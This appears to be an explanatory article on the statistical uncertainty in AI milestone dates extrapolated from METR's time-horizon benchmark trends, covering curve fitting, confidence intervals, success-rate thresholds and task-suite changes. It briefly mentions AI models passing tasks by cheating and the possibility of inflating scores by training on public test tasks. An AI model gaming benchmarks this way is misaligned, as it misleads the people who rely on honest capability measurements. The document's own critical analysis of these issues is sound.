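# Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis for AI milestone dates extrapolated from benchmark trends

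## How a benchmark trend becomes a date

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions that researchers use to score AI models and compare them with each other and over time. If the results of successive models rise along a regular curve, an analyst can extend the curve to estimate when models will reach a chosen level, such as completing software tasks that take a skilled person a month. This estimate is the milestone date. It depends on a few measured quantities and on the assumption that progress will continue in the same pattern, and a modest error in any of these can move the date by months or years.

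The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate (50% unless stated otherwise), where length is the time a skilled human would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure because AI models were reaching the top of ordinary benchmarks ever more quickly, and no common scale could cover both GPT-2, from 2019, and the far stronger models of 2025.

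### From task results to a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on a suite of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first suite, TH1 (March 2025), had 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a second or so. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR hires professionals to attempt the tasks and assigns each task the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of four times is the fourth root of their product. One very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the second suite, TH1.1 (January 2026), has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of those tasks,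 METR had no usable timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, with several independent runs per task. The original study used about eight runs. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new releases, describes a procedure with six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

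AI models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, drawn against the logarithm of human task time:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

*p* is the chance that the AI model completes a task, *t* is the human task time, and *h* and *β* are two numbers fitted separately for each AI model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how sharply *p* changes as *t* moves away from *h*. The fitted values are those that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result (METR, 2026).

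For an AI model with a horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.86, the curve gives a 50% chance of success on a 320-minute task, an 80% chance on a 64-minute task, and a 20% chance on a task of about 27 hours. The model's 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI model works, which is usually much less. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the model may do much better or worse on any one of them. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

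### From horizons to a date

METR fits each horizon from task results alone and only then plots it against the AI model's release date. Nguyen and Fithian stress this point because it means that the growth in the plot is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in a straight line over time. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles in a constant time. They fitted the line by ordinary least squares, the standard method of minimising the squared vertical distances between the data and the line, and got a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. The end points alone give nearly the same doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released a little over six years later, had one of 110 minutes. That is a ratio of 3,300,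 or 11.7 doublings, which is one every six to seven months.

Write *h*₀ for the horizon at a starting date, *t*₀, and *D* for the doubling time. Along the line,

$$\log_2 h(t) = \log_2 h_0 + \frac{t - t_0}{D}$$

Set *h*(*t*) equal to the target and solve for *t*:

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

The logarithm counts how many doublings remain, and the doubling time turns that count into days.

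Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. When METR introduced TH1.1 in January 2026, it estimated the model's horizon at 320 minutes and the doubling time for AI models released since 2023 at 131 days. If the target is 167 hours (10,020 minutes), or one month of work at normal working hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 31.3, which is about 4.97 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that takes 651 days from the model's release and gives a date in early September 2027. Kwa and colleagues, using data that ended in early 2025 and a slower trend, had a central estimate of mid-2029 for the same milestone.

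Starting from one AI model is a simplification, because the fitted line runs through the middle of a scatter of points and need not pass through Opus 4.5. If the AI model chosen as the anchor lies above the line by a factor of 1.5, the date comes out 77 days too early. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and the same calculation from that anchor gives June 2027. A proper calculation uses the fitted intercept and slope, rather than any single result, to find where the line crosses the target.

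The inputs also go out of date. METR has since built a harder suite, TH2. On that suite, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizons of public AI models at up to 27 hours. Going from 27 hours to the 167-hour target takes 2.6 doublings, so on these figures AI models would reach the target about nine and a half months after the release of the model that reached 27 hours.

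Most benchmarks report a percentage of correct answers. A straight line fitted to these scores would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens as it approaches the ceiling. If the curve is logistic, the logarithm of *s*/(100 − *s*), where *s* is the score, rises in a straight line over time, and the forecast date is when that line reaches the value for the target score. The flattening matters when choosing a target, because rising from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than rising from 50% to 90%, and a target of exactly 100% has no date.

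### Where error enters

Most of the possible errors appear in the date formula. The target is a choice, so an error there is one of definition, in that the number may poorly represent what people care about. Correcting it still changes the date. Raising the target to two months of work adds one doubling, which is 131 days in the example, and requiring a higher success rate also makes the date later.

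The formula uses the logarithm of the current horizon, which limits how much errors in that horizon affect the date. An error of a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, whatever the target. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With everything else fixed, the low end gives a date of January 2028 and the high end gives April 2027. Even a tenfold error would shift the date by only 435 days. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting and reported that the horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%. The 320 minutes in the example predate that correction, and reducing them by the full 20% would move the date six weeks later.

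Errors in the slope behave differently, because an error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings still to come. With 4.97 doublings left, each day of error in the doubling time moves the date by about five days. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time gives dates from May 2027 to February 2028, a spread of 268 days. For a target of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the same interval would give a spread of 462 days. The date of a distant milestone is therefore more uncertain than that of a near one, even if the assumed shape of the trend is correct.

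The slope is measured better than the level. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every AI model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line but hardly changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon for this reason. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), supports them. Carrying the uncertainty in human task times through the calculation changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worked example, though, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by 65 days and a factor of 2.3 in the horizon moves it by about 157, so an error in the level can make the date wrong even when the slope is robust.

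The formula also assumes exponential growth, because it uses a single doubling time for the whole period. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, five doublings take 131, 118, 106, 95 and 86 days. That is 536 days in total, compared with 655 if every doubling took 131 days. The two curves can be hard to tell apart over the years already observed, and other curves that fit the past equally well can differ much more in when they reach the target.

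Finally, the formula has no term for changes in the world after the data end. Kwa and colleagues write that more training of AI models to act as agents and the automation of AI research would probably speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it. They attribute most of their uncertainty to such changes and to doubts about whether results on test tasks carry over to real work, but the date range they calculated includes neither. Such a change may already have begun. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on a benchmark index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI itself had probably driven much of the gain, though it had no decisive evidence. Nearly all of that period came after the release of Opus 4.5, so a line fitted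 in January 2026 could hardly have reflected the speedup.

### Three kinds of interval

An honest milestone date comes with a range, and the word "interval" covers three different things that readers and authors often run together.

A confidence interval gives a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true horizon of one AI model or the true slope of the line. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. On the older TH1 suite, for example, METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It computed the interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. One of the method's main developers wrote in METR (2026), which discusses the method's limitations, that they had no idea whether the true figure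 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary with another draw of similar tasks. It does not account for errors that every draw would share, such as human times that are too long on every task.

A prediction interval is meant to contain a future observation. It has to be wider than the confidence interval of the trend line, because the next AI model will not land exactly on the line and its measured horizon will have its own error. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that any AI model would have by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the median as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, which makes 15 to 40 hours a 60% prediction interval. Cotra set it partly by judgement, but such an interval can also be computed from a fitted line.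 The same distinction applies to dates. The day the fitted line crosses 167 hours may differ from the day a company first releases an AI model that measures 167 hours, and the release can come first if that model lies above the trend.

A credible interval contains a stated share of the probability, given the data, the statistical model and a prior, which is what the analyst believed before seeing the data. In an invented example, an analyst starts out thinking that the doubling time could be anything from two months to a year, updates on the benchmark results, and ends with 80% of the probability on dates between March 2027 and May 2028. The analyst can then say that there is an 80% chance that the milestone falls in that period. Most people read any interval this way, but the reading is not valid for a confidence interval. The 80% also depends on the prior and the assumed curve, so another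 analyst with the same data and a different prior can report a different range without having made a mistake.

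## Fixing the milestone: success rate and target level

A forecast date is only as clear as the event it refers to. For a time-horizon trend, the analyst has to fix the share of attempts that must succeed and the length of task that counts. Both choices move the date by the same rule. If one definition of the milestone needs a horizon *r* times as long as another, then on an exponential trend

$$\text{shift in date} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2 r$$

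The shift in the milestone date depends only on the ratio of task lengths, so it is the same however good current AI models are. The same rule applies to a stricter success rate once the analyst converts it into such a ratio.

### Converting a success rate into a delay

On METR's logistic curve, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*β*, where *h* is the AI model's 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. Setting the success rate to *p* and solving for the length gives the horizon at that rate:

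$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At a 50% success rate the bracket equals 1, so *β* has no effect. At a stricter rate *p*, the horizon is log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*β* doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so the gap is smaller when the curve is steeper. At 80%, the gap is 2/*β* doublings.

Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons. That gap equals 2.0 to 2.6 doublings, or about 260 to 340 days if each doubling takes 131 days. The table continues the earlier example, with a horizon of 320 minutes, a *β* of 0.86 and a target of 167 hours.

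| Success rate | Horizon | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Delay | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 320 minutes | 0 | none | September 2027 |
| 80% | 64 minutes | 2.3 | 305 days | July 2028 |
| 95% | 10 minutes | 4.9 | 647 days | June 2029 |
| 99% | 1.5 minutes | 7.7 | 1,010 days | June 2030 |

Requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% delays the milestone by almost three years here. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, the three delays shrink to about 8, 18 and 28 months.

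These delays assume that *β* stays constant as AI models improve, so that the 80% trend runs parallel to the 50% trend. The 2025 data support this assumption, since Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for 80% horizons and 207 days for 50% horizons. Some later AI models fit it less well. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. This tenfold gap corresponds to a *β* near 0.6 and would delay the 80% date by about 440 days.

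Much of that gap may come from the fitting. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. To show the effect, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

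An alternative is to fit one slope for all AI models. In METR's tests this predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes. The gap is back to roughly fivefold and the delay to about 310 days. A shared slope also makes the 50% and 80% trends exactly parallel, so it is the better basis for an 80% date. (Noise in the human task times biases 80% horizons downwards as well.)

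### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

The last two rows of the table extend a curve into a region where the data barely constrain it. METR says it cannot fit 99% horizons without a much larger and cleaner task suite, and estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths.

It takes many tasks to tell high success rates apart. An AI model that succeeds 99% of the time would pass 30 different tasks without a failure about 74% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time would still do so about 21% of the time, so 30 tasks are hardly enough to distinguish them. With 300 tasks, the first model should fail about 3 and the second about 15.

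The tasks must also be varied enough to include whatever would make the AI model fail in real use, and almost none can be faulty. If 2% of tasks are broken or have a wrong answer key, the best possible score is 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every AI model is zero.

The logistic curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit high success rates separately from low ones. METR points out that an AI model's estimated 80% horizon can go down if the model gets better at tasks it usually fails. There is also reason to doubt the ten-minute figure for 95%, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, while the curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily through that range.

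This is a problem because users often care about high success rates. METR notes that some tasks, where errors have serious consequences or are hard to detect, are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. A forecaster can give a date for 50% or 80% success and add that dependable automation would come later. A specific date for 99% success would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

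### A typical task or a random one

"An 80% chance of completing a one-hour task" can mean two things, because one-hour tasks vary in difficulty. It can refer to a one-hour task of average difficulty, or to a task drawn at random from all one-hour tasks. Jonas Moss drew attention to this distinction in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a reanalysis using a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty.

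Suppose an AI model attempts three tasks that each take people an hour, and succeeds on 97% of attempts at the easy one, 80% at the average one and 35% at the hard one. Its success rate is 80% on the task of average difficulty but 71% on a task chosen at random. The two differ because the rate on the easy task can be at most 20 points above 80%, while the rate on the hard task can be up to 80 points below it. If the rate on the average task is 50%, there is equal room above and below. With rates of 88%, 50% and 12%, for example, both definitions give a success rate of 50%.

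Moss estimated that the typical-task horizon at 80% success is roughly ten times the random-task horizon, a gap of 3.3 doublings, but some of his figures imply a larger gap. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated a typical-task horizon of 21.1 minutes and a random-task horizon of 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26. On his exponential trend, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, using the random-task horizon instead of the typical-task one delays the one-month milestone at 80% by 20 months. He argued that the random-task horizon is the one that matters in practice, because a user handing over a task does not know in advance whether it is hard for its length.

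Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon by the average success rate over tasks of a given length, which is the random-task reading. They also found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of pairs of AI model and task, compared with about 60% if length alone determined the chance of success. An 80% success rate therefore mostly reflects the share of tasks an AI model can do.

Moss went further and claimed that METR reports the typical-task horizon, so its 80% figures are about ten times too long. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the opposite is closer to the truth. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the hard tasks of each length already pull the curve down, and it never computes the average difficulty needed for a typical-task figure. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for a typical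 task and 5 for a random one. Kwa expected that better modelling of the noise in task times would raise METR's figure.

Alex Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, had built a similar statistical model. He agreed that the random-task definition is correct, but his 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had overestimated how much difficulty varies. Moss had pooled tasks that people had completed with tasks whose times were only estimates, and errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty. Barry said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human completion time.

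Moss conceded that he had been wrong to call METR's horizon a typical-task horizon, though he doubted that it matched the random-task definition either. A forecaster who divides METR's 80% horizons by ten would therefore be correcting for something the curve already at least partly includes. The true random-task figure remains uncertain, and the difference between 5 and 42 minutes is about three doublings, or 400 days.

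### Measuring AI against human reliability

Any fixed success rate raises the question of whether people would meet it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026), an online essay, proposes a threshold that varies with task length: the longest task on which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. METR recorded how often those people succeeded, so one can fit a logistic curve to them too and find where the two curves cross. With subscript *a* for the AI model and *s* for the people, the crossing is at

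$$\ln t = \frac{\beta_a \ln h_a - \beta_s \ln h_s}{\beta_a - \beta_s}$$

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the people. But the people's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, and it overtook GPT-5's at about 4.5 hours, about twice GPT-5's 50% horizon.

By this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Extended as exponentials, the trends reach one month in December 2026 and November 2030. (The essay's "month" seems to be a calendar month of about 720 hours, so neither date is comparable with those for 167 hours.)

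The trend is so fast because the formula for the crossing point divides by the difference between the human and AI slopes. As an AI model's slope approaches the human one, the crossing point approaches infinity. It jumped from 440 minutes for the previous leader, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to 444 billion minutes (more than 800,000 years) for Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope almost matched the human slope. This happened even though Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable on short tasks than earlier AI models.

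The essay's author warns against taking that number literally. METR's findings about easy tasks point to a more basic problem. Failures on short tasks flatten an AI model's fitted curve, which can move the crossing point further out, so a model can score higher on this measure because it does worse on easy tasks.

The human curve is also unreliable. Kwa and colleagues paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task, but found a human 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. They think this is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. The essay tests the effect by assuming that people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% given by the fitted curve. The crossing point for Opus 4.5 then drops from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes.

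The argument for a human standard is still serious. METR's human curve implies a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks, and if real professionals did anywhere near that badly, a 50% requirement would hold AI models to a standard far above human performance. The proposal needs data from people with a good reason to finish. The date at which AI models overtake people at every task length is less sensitive to the assumed human success rate than the crossing point is. In the essay's projection, which uses a faster-than-exponential curve, that date moves only from September 2026 to April 2027 when the assumed rate at 16 hours rises from 22% to 80%.

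### One month or 125 years

Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing one month, or 167 working hours, as their target. The first is that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees start to produce value after roughly a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's context as they do.

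Both reasons support the precise number only loosely. Ngo had in mind an AI that is general across fields, while METR's horizon covers software and research tasks, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite evidence that onboarding takes from a few weeks to more than a year. Replacing one month with three would add 1.6 doublings, or 208 days.

The definition should also state who would take a month to do the work. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A month of work for a maintainer could therefore take a contractor 5 to 18 months, which would make the milestone date 300 to 550 days later.

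Moss also computed dates for a horizon of 125 years. He linked this target to the "automated coder" of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast. An automated coder is an AI that could take over the coding work of an AI developer. The 125-year figure makes more sense as a guess at how high the measured horizon must go before AI can do all of the real work than as the length of a job, because no one could time a person on a task that long, as they could on a one-month task. Someone who thinks test tasks are much easier for AI than real projects of the same length would guess high.

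METR gives some reasons to think so. Its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. None of the tasks involves several rounds of exchange with a person, so METR sees no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could work alone for three years or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

A horizon of 125 years is 1,500 months, or 10.6 doublings beyond one month. At 131 days each, those doublings add 1,382 days and move the example date from September 2027 to June 2031. METR's interval for the doubling time gives a spread of 838 days for this target, compared with 268 for one month. The assumption of exponential growth is also more doubtful for this target. Kwa and colleagues observe that an AI able to do every task that human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system arrived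 soon after the one-month milestone, the dates for the one-month and 125-year milestones could be close together.

For most purposes, one month is the better target for a trend extrapolation because it is closer to the length of tasks that someone has timed. Someone who cares about full automation of coding may still need the larger target, but should treat it as uncertain and give it a range. Raising or lowering that target by a factor of ten, to 1,250 or 12 years, makes the date 435 days later or earlier.

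### Thresholds on percentage benchmarks

When the milestone is a score, the equivalent choice is between target levels such as 80% and 95% correct. The dates for those two levels can be far apart because the logistic curve flattens near its ceiling. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in a year. The curve then reaches 80% after one more year, 95% about 13 months after that, and 99% another 14 months later. The 15 points from 80% to 95% take two and a half times as long as the 15 points from 50% to 65%. If the rise from 20% to 50% had taken three years, the rise from 80% to 95% would take almost three and a half.

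Faulty questions can stretch the top of the curve much further. If 4% of the answer keys are wrong, no AI model can score above 96% except by luck or by reproducing the errors. A curve that levels off at 96%, fitted to the same rise from 20% to 50%, takes about 25 months to go from 80% to 95%. If 6% are wrong, the curve never reaches 95%. The 96% ceiling moves the date for 80% by only about a month. A date for a score in the nineties is therefore hard to judge without knowing what share of the questions has a correct answer key.

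## Error in the benchmark scores

Even if every answer key is correct, a score depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Equally good questions on the same subject would have given a slightly different score. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool, the typical size of that difference is the standard error,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. An AI model that scores 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

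How far this error shifts a date depends on how fast scores are rising. In the earlier example, a logistic trend climbs from 20% to 50% in a year. At 80%, it gains about 1.8 points a month, so one standard error shifts the date by about a month. At 95%, the standard error on the same 500 questions is only 1.0 point, but the trend has slowed to about 0.55 points a month, so one standard error shifts the date by almost two months.

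### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula assumes that results are independent, so it understates the error when they are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. An AI model that misreads a passage can get several questions wrong at once, so the test provides less information than 9,622 independent questions would. Miller corrected for this by measuring how much results on the same passage vary together, which raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error almost doubled on MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

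If each group has *m* questions and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Suppose the 500 questions form 50 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3. The standard error then grows from 1.8 to 3.4 points, and the one-month error in the example becomes almost two months.

Repeated runs cause the same problem. An analyst who runs each of the 500 questions eight times and enters 4,000 results into the simple formula gets a standard error of 0.6 points. That is too small, because eight answers to one question reveal little about how the AI model would do on other questions. Miller's remedy is to average the runs for each question first and then compute the error across questions. With *K* runs per question,

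$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_q + V_r/K}{n}$$

where *V*<sub>q</sub> is the variance of the true success rates between questions and *V*<sub>r</sub> is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's illustration, success rates range evenly from 0 to 1, which makes *V*<sub>q</sub> 1/12 and *V*<sub>r</sub> 1/6. Six runs per question cut the squared error by five ninths compared with one run, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

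Whether the error should include *V*<sub>q</sub> depends on the milestone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the milestone is a score of 95% on one named benchmark, the questions are fixed and only the variation between runs counts, so the simple formula gives too wide an interval. If the benchmark stands for a broader skill, as it does in most forecasts, both *V*<sub>q</sub> and the variation between runs count.

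Comparisons between AI models are more precise than single scores, because AI models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works through the case of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two AI models score around 50% and an analyst treats their scores as unrelated, the scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the AI models problem by problem, and averaging over many runs, reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. In such paired comparisons Wang found that the variation between runs is usually larger than the variation between questions, so repeated runs help more than they do for a single score. (Software for these corrections is now easy to find. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that computes grouped and paired errors from the output of standard testing programs.)

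This gives forecasters another reason to trust a trend's slope more than the latest score, whose error is not reduced.

### Few long tasks, wide intervals

A time horizon has the same sources of error, but its precision depends less on the total number of tasks than on how many are near the horizon. If the slope of the logistic curve is known, the information a run provides about the horizon is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, 0.06 at 94% and 0.02 at 98%. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), an online critique, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks of up to four minutes and on 94% at tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour. More than a third of TH1.1 therefore provides very little information about the model's horizon.

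The scores of the most capable AI models depend mostly on the long tasks, and there are few of them. TH1 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and TH1.1 has 31, none longer than 30 hours. The table shows how the interval widens as a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in a suite, with the width converted to days at 131 days per doubling.

| AI model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Width in doublings | Width in days |
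|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TH1.1 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.7 | 226 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 3.5 | 462 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.1 | 275 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 477 |

The long tasks added in TH1.1 cut the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks of the new suite, and its interval was wide again. Its upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task. The interval is lopsided because successes on tasks of several hours rule out a short horizon, but the suite has no tasks of 40 or 60 hours that the AI model could fail. METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1, and a METR employee said in reply to the critique that the true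 horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could accurately measure.

METR's bootstrap randomly draws task families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, and refits the curve each time. This correctly accounts for the correlation among related tasks and among repeated runs. That matters because repeated runs add little information. They all had the same outcome in 83% of the cases that Nguyen and Fithian examined. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.7, for example, six runs provide only as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

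But METR runs the bootstrap separately for each AI model, so the intervals on its plot do not show how much of the error the AI models share. One objection in the critique is that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. The METR employee answered that most differences between AI models are significant, because the uncertainty comes largely from the choice of tasks. This is a good defence of the ranking, but it does not make the latest AI model's horizon any more certain.

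### Fourteen tasks

The best-known complaint about the suite is *How to game the METR plot*, published in December 2025 by the pseudonymous shash42. Shash42 wrote that the best AI models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, and that TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its measured horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks of two to four hours. Shash42 suspected that most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and that Anthropic may have been reluctant to train that skill for safety reasons. The topics of the tasks are public, so a company could also raise its models' horizons, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar material.

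A comment on the essay gives a rough idea of how much one task affects a model's measured horizon. Opus 4.5 had an average success rate of 75% and about twice the horizon of GPT-5, which had 70%, so five points corresponded to roughly one doubling. If METR's weighting of tasks is ignored, one task out of 170 is 0.6 points, or about 16 days of progress at the 131-day doubling time. An AI model that happens to solve three extra tasks therefore looks about seven weeks more advanced than it should.

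Shash42's further claim that the logistic curve produces exponential growth almost automatically is weak. A METR employee replaced the logistic with a different curve and still got an exponential trend. Another reader used a method that assumes no particular curve and got a similar trend, though with wider intervals. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths in the suite being roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and average success rates having risen at a roughly constant pace. The curve could not have created that steady rise, which is a fact about AI models.

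METR largely agrees about the number of tasks. It wrote in January 2026 that the suite's size had been adequate at first but was becoming a problem, and that it makes little sense to care whether an AI model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. More money would not fix this quickly. METR and the research group Epoch AI built a set of much longer tasks, called MirrorCode, but AI models had partly mastered it before it was finished.

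METR's analysis of Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a few tasks changing a model's horizon. When METR dropped the public tasks, which make up about 15% of TH1.1, the horizons of most AI models changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. If horizons double every 131 days, that fall would move a date extrapolated from Opus 4.6 alone 97 days later. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that contributes five tasks to the suite. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs on four of those tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

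Because the tasks are public, the AI model may have seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 also does well on other program-optimisation problems. However, a suite with two or ten such tasks would have been just as reasonable and would have given a different horizon.

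### New tasks and new test software

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 shows how changing the tasks affects horizon estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that AI models could pass by cheating. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models. The last column of the table converts each change in horizon into days of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

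| AI model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change | Days of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −82 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −162 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +30 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +48 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +19 |

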